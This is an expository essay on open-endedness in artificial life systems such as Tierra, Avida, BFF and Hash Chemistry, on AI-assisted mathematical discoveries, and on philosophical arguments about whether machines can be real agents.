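*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) defines open-endedness by comparing a system with what it could do in isolation. Under a fixed rule, an isolated row of w cells, each holding 0 or 1, must repeat itself within 2ʷ steps, which is 1,024 steps for ten cells. Adams and colleagues connect the row to a second system, its environment, which can change the row's rule as it runs. They call the row open-ended if its states or its rules take longer than 2ʷ steps to repeat, and if no single fixed rule could produce the same sequence of states in an isolated row. For example, no fixed rule could turn 0110 into 1001 at one step and into 0000 at another.

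Three ways of changing the rule were tested. The most successful made the rule depend on the row's own state, and only that one continued to work well as the rows got longer.

Under this definition, a system that always applies the same rule cannot be open-ended. Adams and colleagues deliberately exclude Rule 30, even though it continually generates new patterns on an unlimited row. But the row and its environment can together follow one fixed set of rules, so a system with fixed rules can still contain an open-ended part. The definition also doesn't require the new states to be interesting. If the row's rule were chosen at random at every step, the row would almost certainly qualify, although it might produce only noise.

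Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues proposed testing instead whether observers have to keep revising their model of the system. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) gives examples from simulations of evolving virtual creatures. A creature with longer limbs than any before it fits the existing model. If all earlier creatures moved like snakes, one that walks on legs requires a change to the model, though walking is still a way of moving over land. One that flies requires a new concept. Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it continually produces novelties like walking and flight.

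In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025) concludes that many simulations cannot be open-ended by this standard, because their fixed code determines in advance everything that could happen. She thinks an open-ended simulation would need code that can modify itself. Some biologists go further and argue that no algorithm can go beyond the world its programmer defined.

Taylor's account of biology suggests that fixed rules do not prevent a system from producing new things. Wings evolved without any change in the laws of physics, which had always allowed flight. The model of the system had to change, because it left out something the system could do. A fixed program might surprise its observers in the same way if its rules allow much more than anyone has described. Fixed code can also run programs that rewrite themselves, as a universal machine does.

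Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer sees a series of things the system has made and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over any chance events. The series is *novel* if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ that is harder to predict:

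E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the series always helps, so that for any t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Output is novel if it keeps getting harder to predict from what the observer has learned so far, and learnable if seeing more of it improves the observer's predictions. Random noise on a television isn't novel in this sense, because once someone has learned that every brightness is equally likely, no later picture is harder to predict than the last. Switching between unrelated channels may bring a surprise each time, but the sequence isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help anyone predict the next. A counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on isn't novel to anyone who has worked out the rule, since they can predict every number. For a person who can find no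 pattern in the middle column of the cellular automaton Rule 30, the column is no different from noise, so it isn't open-ended for them either.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, as open-ended within the game of Go. It improved by playing against itself, and successive versions found winning moves that professionals would rarely have considered. Human players got better by studying these moves, but later versions still beat those players. Another DeepMind system, AdA, learned to do tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training and then levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

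Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and entirely familiar to an alien with much better technology. Someone who knew a deterministic system's rules and could run them faster than the system itself would find nothing new in it. This fits ordinary usage, because people who ask whether a machine can produce something new normally mean new to us.

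### Must a finite machine run out?

A deterministic machine with finite memory and no input must eventually repeat a state, so it cannot produce new things forever. López-Díaz and colleagues built this limit into a numerical measure of open-endedness, on which a deterministic network that settles into a single cycle scores zero. But they call Earth's biosphere "effectively open-ended" because it has continued to produce new forms without any clear sign of running out, even though it is finite and its physics and chemistry have hardly changed in four billion years. Taylor is also interested in effective open-endedness, since a system may have more possible forms than evolution could reach within the lifetime of the universe.

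The limit is therefore real but usually too distant to matter, and a machine that receives outside input doesn't have to repeat at all.

None of this shows that a machine will produce anything interesting before it repeats, because a large enough counter takes just as long to return to its starting state. Early attempts to evolve programs inside computers ran into difficulty much sooner, for reasons unrelated to the number of possible states.

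### Parasites and logic functions

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer whose memory held programs that copied themselves, with occasional random errors. Ray wrote the first program by hand, using 80 instructions. The system divided processor time among the programs, and a "reaper" made room in memory by deleting the oldest programs or those that had made the most errors, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Ray gave the programs no task, and those that copied themselves faster left more copies.

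Much shorter programs soon appeared that had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Some hosts then became immune to these parasites, and new parasites got round the immunity. Other programs used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Ray had not programmed any of this. Describing it takes concepts such as "parasite" and "immunity", which aren't needed to describe the original program. By Banzhaf's standard, Tierra therefore produced new kinds of things, although its instruction set and virtual computer stayed the same.

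Ray hoped Tierra would produce a parallel to the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups first appeared in the fossil record (JMU's *Tierra*, an extract from his work). Nothing on that scale followed, and *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) calls Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting".

Avida, a later system of the same type, lets programs run faster if they perform useful calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complicated ability can evolve. Programs could read 32-bit strings and earned extra speed for performing any of nine logic functions. NAND was the only logic operation among the 26 available instructions. The easiest functions need a single NAND and doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, outputs 1 wherever its two inputs match. It is XOR followed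 by NOT, so it needs five NANDs, and it multiplied a program's speed by 32.

The first program in each population could copy itself but could not perform any of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, and in every case the programs just before it appeared could already perform at least four simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of them, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it did not evolve in any of 50 populations.

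The researchers followed one lineage in detail. Its first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed that ability. The program also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions, so evolution had mostly reused existing parts. The mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU had destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that earlier mutation in the program that performed EQU, the program lost EQU, which showed that EQU depended on a mutation that was very harmful when it first occurred.

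The experiment shows how selection can build a complicated ability from one logic operation and a few dozen other instructions. It also shows why such a system stalls. The researchers rewarded only nine functions, and the most common program at the end of this lineage performed all of them, so its descendants could gain only by copying themselves more efficiently.

Taylor explains more generally that if the standard for success never changes, a population improves until no available mutation helps, and then stops. Organisms can avoid this by changing the conditions for one another, as Tierra's parasites and hosts did, but that only keeps them changing within the same set of possibilities. Evolution in nature has a further advantage because physical parts have many properties. Feathers that kept an animal warm could later help it fly. An instruction in a virtual computer usually does only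 one thing, and most simulated worlds are very simple, so much less can evolve in them.

### Programs that copy themselves, from random bytes

Tierra and Avida both started with a program that could already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wanted to know whether such programs would appear without anyone writing one. They worked mainly with BFF, a version of a deliberately minimal programming language called Brainfuck. A BFF program is a string of bytes, and two movable heads mark positions on it. The language has ten instructions:

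- Four move one of the two heads one place left or right.
- Two add 1 to, or subtract 1 from, the byte under head 0.
- Two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, one in each direction.
- Two mark the start and end of a loop, which repeats until the byte under head 0 is zero.

Ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions, and the other 246 do nothing when the program reaches them. The heads move over the same string that contains the instructions, so a program can overwrite itself.

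Each run started with 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs of 64 random bytes each. In each round, called an epoch, the software paired programs at random, joined each pair into a 128-byte string and ran it until the program stopped or had read 8,192 characters. The software then cut the string in half and put both halves back. It also changed a few bytes at random. There was no fitness function to score the programs or choose which should survive.

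One self-replicator that appeared used a three-instruction loop. The loop moved one head back a place, copied the byte at the other head to that position, and moved the other head forward. It wrote the copy starting from the far end of the joined string, so the new program came out backwards, but it still worked because the original was a palindrome.

A collection full of copies compresses much better than random bytes, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used compression to detect when replicators had taken over. This happened in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. They compared these with 1,000 runs under each of three other conditions:

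| Starting programs | Length of run | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |
| Random | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one replicator written by hand | 128 epochs | 22% |

The 128-epoch runs show that the random starting bytes rarely contained a replicator that went on to take over. Replicators could also arise without mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

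The choice of language strongly affected whether replicators appeared. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, replicators took over nearly all runs within 1,000 epochs. The researchers also tried SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is not positive. SUBLEQ can perform any computation, but no replicators appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they inserted a replicator by hand, it often spread quickly. So a language that can perform any computation allows self-replication, but whether a replicator appears may depend largely on how long the shortest one is.

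In some experiments, new kinds of replicator followed the first. With the instructions of the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor, the earliest replicators copied themselves by a roundabout method. Better ones that used the chip's block-copying instructions later replaced them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such a system could produce.

### A simpler way to find replicators

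Two of the same researchers contributed to a July 2026 reappraisal. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a program to recognise replicators directly, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over. The program placed a candidate next to random bytes, ran the pair, and did the same with each resulting copy and new random bytes, for five rounds in total. It repeated this five-round test several times and checked whether most of the bytes came out the same.

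With this detector, they counted how many programs each method had to test, on average, before it found a replicator:

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Random programs, with every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs modifying one another in BFF | 5 million |
| Random programs, with bytes as common as those BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, with about half the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |
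| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one program apart, which simplifies copying.

Well-tuned random sampling therefore needed only about one-fiftieth as many programs as interaction did. This undermines the idea that interacting programs are unusually good at discovering replicators. Interaction did better than untuned sampling, but people could easily do better still by choosing the bytes sensibly. However, the best sampling method relied on knowing which bytes are instructions and where the heads should start, and the interacting programs had no such help.

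Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators have to be built in stages from smaller pieces that programs have copied. They cancelled any interaction that combined pieces beyond a certain level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they did not take over.

Random sampling can find a replicator without any interaction between programs, but the replicator can spread only if it runs next to other programs and copies itself over them. Spreading matters for open-endedness because the copies can then mutate and compete. Random sampling alone can keep finding replicators, but it doesn't build on the ones it has already found.

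### Patterns of any size

Avida's programs ran out of rewards because people had to specify each one. *Hash Chemistry*, a family of models by Hiroki Sayama and colleagues, avoids this with a *hash function*, which turns any piece of data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. The paper *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews the models up to July 2026. In the most successful kind of model, a pattern is a connected group of cells on a grid, and each occupied cell has one of 1,000 types. The hash function gives each pattern a score between 0 and 1. When two patterns compete, the one with the higher score copies itself over the other, with occasional errors.

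The hash function accepts patterns of any size, so a larger one might always score higher. There are only 1,000 one-cell patterns, and if their scores are effectively random, the best should be about 0.999. Three cells in a row can form a billion patterns, so the best score should be about 0.999999999. Larger patterns offer even more chances of a high score, so there is always some advantage to growing.

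Whether the patterns did grow depended on the version:

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Groups of particles moving in space | Larger groups evolved, but growth was limited and the model was slow |
| Groups with no positions in space | Groups continued to grow, but there was little variety |
| First version on a grid | No meaningful adaptation or growth |
| Connected patterns on a grid | Patterns grew and interacted in space, with more variety |
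| Connected patterns that compete with neighbours | Patterns grew larger |

In another variation, the hash function sometimes scored the two competitors as a pair, so that pattern A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. A moderate amount of pair scoring increased the number of different patterns that appeared, because no pattern could beat all the others.

The growth looked less impressive in longer runs. Horiguchi and Sayama ran the version with connected patterns for 20,000 steps, ten times as long as before. On grids up to 300 cells wide, typical patterns stayed at two or three cells, although previously unseen patterns kept appearing. On only slightly wider grids, some runs suddenly produced patterns with tens of thousands of cells.

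The giants spread because of their size, not their scores. The software chose competitors by picking occupied cells at random, so a pattern with twice as many cells competed about twice as often and had more chances to copy itself. As average size rose, average scores tended to fall. On small grids, the edge had prevented giants by cutting off patterns that reached it. When the researchers joined opposite edges, removing the boundary, giants appeared in 29 of 30 runs, including runs on small grids.

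Horiguchi and Sayama describe size as only a simple stand-in for complexity. It is especially weak here because changing a single cell normally gives a pattern a completely different score. No part of a pattern can perform a function that a larger pattern reuses, whereas Avida's early logic functions were reused in this way. An observer also can't learn much about future winners from the current one. The stream of new patterns on small grids may therefore be more like the output of a counter or a noisy television than like Tierra's parasites.

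### New theorems

AI models have recently produced a different kind of evidence, in the form of mathematical results that nobody knew before. One concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It is about functions built from addition and multiplication that turn one list of numbers into another, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y).

Another function of the same kind undoes this one by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches space near each point, and here it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some function of this kind undoes the original.

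"A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, discusses a counterexample found with the AI model Fable, which shows that the conjecture is false for three or more variables. To check it, a person only has to calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. Tao notes that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

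In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that he had found it with Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

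Neither result can have been a stored answer, because no answer existed yet. Both results are strong evidence against the claim that a system made of fixed arithmetic operations can only repeat what people have put into it. The models relied on concepts and methods they had learned from people, but so do human mathematicians, as Turing pointed out in his reply about "really new" work.

The Riemann proof also raises a problem for definitions that exclude the exploration of a fixed set of possibilities. Lean's rules determine in advance which proofs are valid, yet this proof was new in every sense that matters to a mathematician. In principle, a program could find it by writing out and checking every possible string of symbols, but even if each line offered only two choices, there would be 2 to the power of 17 million combinations to try.

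People still set the aims. They had posed both problems long before the models existed and decided what would count as a solution. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the central idea for its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, but computer scientists had been asking for decades how fast 3-SAT can be solved.

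A few discoveries don't show that a system can keep producing new things. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues argued that the large models of the time were not yet open-ended, and that training on ever larger fixed datasets was unlikely to make them so. The models of 2026 can clearly go beyond their training data. But people have kept building better models, giving them problems and judging the results, so the steady flow of discoveries comes from people and models together. A direct test would be to let one model choose its own problems for a long time, without retraining it, and see whether mathematicians still find its later results both surprising and easier to understand because of the earlier ones.

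## Is living agency beyond any algorithm?

People chose the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis as problems for AI models to work on, and some philosophers and biologists think machines will always need someone else to set their aims. They argue that nothing made of computational parts can be a real agent, meaning one that acts for reasons of its own. Some of their claims predict what machines will fail to do, and anyone can check those. Other claims would not be refuted even if machines could do everything people can.

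### An argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that mathematics rules out *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). They define this as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well with the problems people face. In outline, they reason as follows:

1. Building an AGI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
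2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, we need a mathematical model that lets us predict that behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such models for complex systems.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore, an AGI is impossible.

They compare this conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine and think it holds even for machines with the general intelligence of a crow. The earlier paper *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) extends the conclusion to insects.

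The 2021 paper uses "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems" such as steam engines, cars and computers. The same variables always describe a logic system, whereas a child who learns to swim acquires new kinds of movement that the old variables don't cover. A logic system is also *ergodic*, which means that over a long period it spends time in each region of its possible states in proportion to the region's size. Long observation therefore reveals how it behaves, but watching children in a playground would never reveal a fixed pattern. Finally, a car works in much the same way on any suitable road, while many animals change their behaviour in new surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that complex systems have no fixed variables for equations to describe and that statisticians can't draw representative samples from them.

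### Does AI have to copy the brain?

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, objects to several of the premises. He thinks the fourth is ambiguous because it could mean either that nobody knows a mathematical method for predicting complex systems or that no such method could exist. He argues that the book asserts the second but supports only the first. The book contains no proof like Turing's for the halting problem. It says that finding such a method would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport replies that nobody could have imagined calculus before its invention either.

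Against the second premise, he distinguishes simulation from emulation. In his terms, one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. Two programs that sort a list by different methods simulate each other without emulating each other. Most AI researchers want only simulation, and there is no standard brain to copy. People's abilities vary, so an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

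Landgrebe and Smith sometimes write as if the model had to be exact, and Rapaport replies that all models leave things out. People also act on incomplete knowledge, and a driverless car could be worth having without being perfectly safe. Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that their argument requires perfection. They say that because mathematics can describe only regularities, nobody can model intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence of a parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error.

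The third premise is also weak because predicting a system is a different task from building something that behaves like it. If two programs run the logistic map from slightly different starting values, neither can be used to predict the other for long, yet both behave in the same chaotic way. Similarly, someone can hold a good conversation without being able to predict what anyone else would have said in their place.

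Trained systems are a direct test of the second and third premises. Engineers trained language models without a predictive model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith anticipated this reply. They count neural networks as logic systems and describe training as a way of obtaining a mathematical model implicitly. They object that recorded conversations come from complex systems and so are never a representative sample of future conversations, and that a model fitted to them will soon fail in ways that no person would. This version of the argument is a forecast about what trained models can do and doesn't depend on copying the brain.

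### The forecasts and the models of 2026

In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that chatbots still could not smoothly book a room or a flight, and that a machine capable of spontaneous, humanlike conversation over a longer period was unreachable. Rapaport quotes their book as saying that it is impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. In the book, they also predicted that machines would respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question and would keep failing to understand puns.

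These forecasts have turned out badly. Current models routinely explain puns. OpenAI's personal agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a customer's accounts, according to Fortune's "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (December 2026). "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is a demanding test because a persuader has to respond to what a particular person has just said.

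The 2021 paper also says that trained systems do not generalise to cases that are rare or missing in their training data. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small games whose rules the player has to work out. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, "ARC-AGI-3", March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize figures, reported in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", November 2026).

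The paper also gave the example of a self-driving car in the dense traffic of downtown San Francisco, a situation for which it said nobody could sample adequate training data. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars in the city since 2023.

In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument and apply it to language models such as ChatGPT. They say these models understand nothing and only compute the most likely continuation of a text, which makes them narrow AI with a very large repertoire. But in the first edition they called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. If mastery means using language well, the models of 2026 are strong evidence against the argument. If mastery also requires a kind of understanding that need not affect what a speaker says, the models don't refute the argument, but it can no longer be used to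 predict how well machines will converse.

The claim about insects has held up better. It uses a definition from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to stay alive and reproduce. No robot does this in the wild. That may only be because the engineering is hard, since the general argument that it is impossible is the same one that failed for conversation.

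### Working out what matters

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, start from what living things do. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where problems are ill-defined and useful cues are scarce and ambiguous.
2. Before an organism can solve a problem by following rules, it has to realise what is relevant.
3. Algorithms exist in a "small world", a predefined formal frame in which every problem is already well defined.
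4. Relevance cannot be completely formalised, so no algorithm can completely capture the process of realising it.
5. Things are relevant to a system only if it has goals of its own.
6. Such goals arise from a body that continually makes and maintains itself, and that can die.
7. Therefore, only organisms are true agents.

They call the process in the second step *relevance realization*. What is relevant depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, has to drill through water as if it were syrup, whereas a porpoise is hardly affected by the water's stickiness but has to deal with how it flows.

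Jaeger and colleagues support the fourth step by arguing that the features that matter in different situations share no property by which a program could recognise them all, and that nobody can list them in advance. They also argue that a program searching for a solution needs limits on where to search. If it finds those limits by another search, that search needs limits too, and so on. They accept that algorithms can approximate relevance realization, but compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unproved.

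The regress stops if something other than a search supplies the first limits. Evolution supplied them for bacteria. *E. coli*, for example, alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards more sugar. Jaeger and colleagues call this an evolved automatism and count it as basic relevance realization. Yet a programmer could write the same rule in a few lines, without a general theory of relevance.

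A fixed set of instructions doesn't determine which concepts a trained system uses, because training can supply them. To understand the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a reader has to connect "it" with the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A language model's code contains nothing about trophies or suitcases, so the connection has to come from the trained weights. Similarly, Claude represents its position in a line of text along helical curves, which nobody programmed it to do.

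Jaeger and colleagues answer that people still supply the frame, if only indirectly, in machine learning without labelled examples, because they choose the data, the objective and the form of the input. That is true, but a bacterium did not choose its receptors either, so the better question is how far a system can go beyond the frame it was given. The games in ARC-AGI-3 only partly test this, because their designers fixed the possible moves, so each game is still a small world.

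The comparison with Gödel's theorem does not show that a program must miss what is relevant in the situations it meets. If nobody can write down a complete theory of relevance, it follows at most that no program contains one. Organisms are limited too, and Jaeger and colleagues say that no limited being could construct such a theory.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

In 2022 Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman developed the part of this argument that concerns *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an organism with a goal. Kauffman's favourite illustration is an engine block, which can power a car but can also serve as a tractor's chassis, hold down papers or crack coconuts on its corners. No list of its uses is complete, and nobody could deduce that it can crack coconuts from the fact that it can power a car. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*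 (2021), Kauffman and Roli argue that set theory therefore cannot be applied to affordances, so no mathematical theory based on sets could deduce how life will evolve.

*Emergence of Organisms* (2020) gives the example of robots that sweep a floor. The floor has bumps, which tend to be near the sockets where the robots recharge. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, so it can reach the sockets faster. The robot's designers did not foresee that a dent could be useful.

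A system can find a new use without a list of all possible uses. If the robot's software repeats whatever movements have recently led to faster charging, it can exploit the dent without any concept of a dent. It would fail only if its sensors couldn't distinguish the places where the dent helped from those where it didn't. The critics think this limit is important because living things can evolve new senses, while a robot normally keeps the sensors it was built with.

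However, a machine can grow a new sensor. In the 1950s the cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed current through a solution of iron salts, in which fine metal threads grew and dissolved. He rewarded the device with more current when its threads responded to sound, and it came to distinguish between two tones. The device was not alive, so developing a new sense does not require life. But it was not just a program either, because it depended on chemistry that nobody had written as instructions. It is better evidence for the critics' view that a body matters than for their view that the body must be alive.

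### Goals from a body that can die

In a living cell, enzymes make the materials for the membrane, the membrane maintains the conditions the enzymes need, and metabolism replaces both as they wear out. Biologists call this self-production *autopoiesis*. If it stops, the cell dies. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that staying alive is an intrinsic goal, arising from the cell's own organisation. A machine's purposes, in contrast, are imposed by its designers or users. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a system that cannot perish or suffer damage has no reason to act, and that this is why someone else has to start an algorithm running.

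One reply is that simulated physics can contain self-maintaining systems. In 1974 Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe presented autopoiesis in a paper that included a computer simulation of it. Particles moved around a grid, and a catalyst turned pairs of them into links. The links joined into a closed chain around the catalyst. Links in the chain sometimes decayed, and new ones from inside drifted into the gap and repaired it. In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela discovered that the repair depended on a rule missing from the published description. The rule kept loose links near the chain from joining one another. With it, a few fixed instructions are enough to produce a simulated boundary that maintains itself.

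In 2022 Zane Thornburg and colleagues ran a much more detailed simulation, which covered the metabolism, growth and gene activity of a bacterium with only 493 genes over a full cell cycle. Jaeger and colleagues rely on a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that no algorithm can completely model a system whose parts all produce one another. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied to Rosen by expressing this mutual production in the lambda calculus, a notation for computable functions. They concluded that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating it, but added that life might have other properties that are harder to compute.

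The critics answer that a simulated cell is not a cell, just as a simulated storm does not get anyone wet. Jaeger and colleagues say that treating the world as a computation confuses a model of the world with the world itself, and that a simulation can approximate an organism but never capture everything it might do.

This answer is stronger as a claim about what the simulation is than as a claim about how it would behave. Jaeger and colleagues hold that life needs no new forces and is fully compatible with the known laws of physics. If a computer can follow those laws as precisely as necessary, a simulation of every molecule in an animal and its surroundings should behave like an animal, even if no one could list beforehand what it might do. Small errors would grow, so the simulation would eventually diverge from any particular animal, as an identical twin would. A critic who denies that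 it would behave like an animal has to say that the relevant physics cannot be computed precisely enough. That is possible, but none of the arguments about relevance or self-production shows it.

A second reply is that whether a system pursues a goal need not depend on where the goal came from. Natural selection gave rats a taste for sugar that they did not choose. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so its defence of the nest does not serve its own survival. People on hunger strike act against the basic goal of staying alive. Defenders of the biological view can say that all these goals developed from the goal of staying alive, but this is a claim about the goals' history. A goal that an engineer gives a machine can still guide its actions, and researchers can test for this in the same ways they do with animals, such as by blocking the usual route or making the result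 less desirable.

The tests may not settle whether a goal is the system's own. Suppose two robots forage for fuel in exactly the same way, but one continually rebuilds its own parts and the other goes to a repair shop. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the first is closer to having a goal of its own. The distinction doesn't help predict where the robots will go next, but it could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether either robot has interests that people ought to respect.

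### Turning the argument into measurements

The most recent work on this approach is more open to artificial agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, criticise accounts that treat agency as a basic gift of life without explaining how it could arise. They also reject accounts so broad that a flame or a thermostat would qualify. They separate four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does |
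|---|---|
| Autonomy | Remakes the parts and constraints that keep it going |
| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states in which it can survive |
| Agency | Changes how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures |
| Open-endedness | Changes which variables, senses and actions matter to it |

In this paper, goal-directedness has to serve the system's own survival, so a torpedo that reaches its target by different routes would not qualify. The paper also distinguishes reproduction from agency, describing artificial vesicles, tiny polymer bubbles that grow and multiply, as organised matter that does not yet act as an agent.

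To make such judgements testable, López-Díaz and Gershenson propose several measures. One, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal with a useful response. Each interpreter gets a weight W according to how much the system's survival depends on it, and the index is

SCI = (total W of working interpreters that the system itself makes or maintains) / (total W of all its interpreters).

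If a bacterium makes a sugar receptor with a weight of 6 and depends on an experimenter's device with a weight of 2, its index is 6/8, or 0.75. A thermostat scores 0 because a factory made the part that senses temperature. Another measure is whether a system's actions can be predicted better from its internal variables, present surroundings and history than from its surroundings and history alone, and whether disrupting those internal variables makes it worse at surviving in new conditions.

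These are proposals, and López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the programme as preliminary. They say it would count against their theory if, for example, disrupting the supposed anticipation had no specific effect on behaviour. They also propose disabling part of a system and checking whether the system restores it, which should help distinguish real self-maintenance from support supplied by the experimenter.

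By their account, current AI systems, however skilled, lack self-made interpreters, and their own survival is not at stake. But they say artificial systems could become more lifelike. They use the term "neomachines" for machines that partly produce and revise their own ways of sensing and acting, and they think some might eventually be wholly artificial. Jaeger and colleagues, by contrast, call the hope for purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people a "pipe dream". The two positions are compatible if a neomachine needs a self-maintaining body as well as a program. In that case, the obstacle is what engineers have built so far, and the simplicity of logic gates has little to do with it.

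### Rules, norms and the Chinese room

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues separately that language models trained with human feedback cannot follow norms. Sarma holds that a true agent must treat some actions as forbidden whatever the benefit, and must stop when it is about to take one. For example, a pilot stops relying on instruments that contradict each other, while an autopilot goes on optimising. Training with human feedback combines accuracy, politeness, safety and other values into a single score, so Sarma concludes that the model can only trade these values off against one another.

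The single score guides training, but the model does not have to calculate it when it runs. Training could produce a network that refuses a certain request whatever else is at stake, since networks can compute a rule such as "if A, stop" as easily as NAND. Natural selection also favours a single quantity, reproductive success, and it produced people who keep some promises whatever the consequences. Sarma would answer that the network's refusal only mimics a norm, because optimisation determined every step that led to it. If so, two systems could refuse in all the same cases and only one would be following a norm.

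The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument of this type in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room and following an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules let him pass back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle doesn't understand Chinese, so he concluded that carrying out a program is never enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

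Searle's argument concerns meaning more than behaviour. He assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a person's, so the performance of language models can't count for or against his argument. He also accepted that some machines can think, since, as Rapaport notes, he considered our bodies and brains to be machines. He thought brains produce understanding through their particular physical powers, which a program does not acquire just by having the right structure. Even if he was right, a computer could still give the room's answers, and someone who acted on them would be affected just as if a person had given them.

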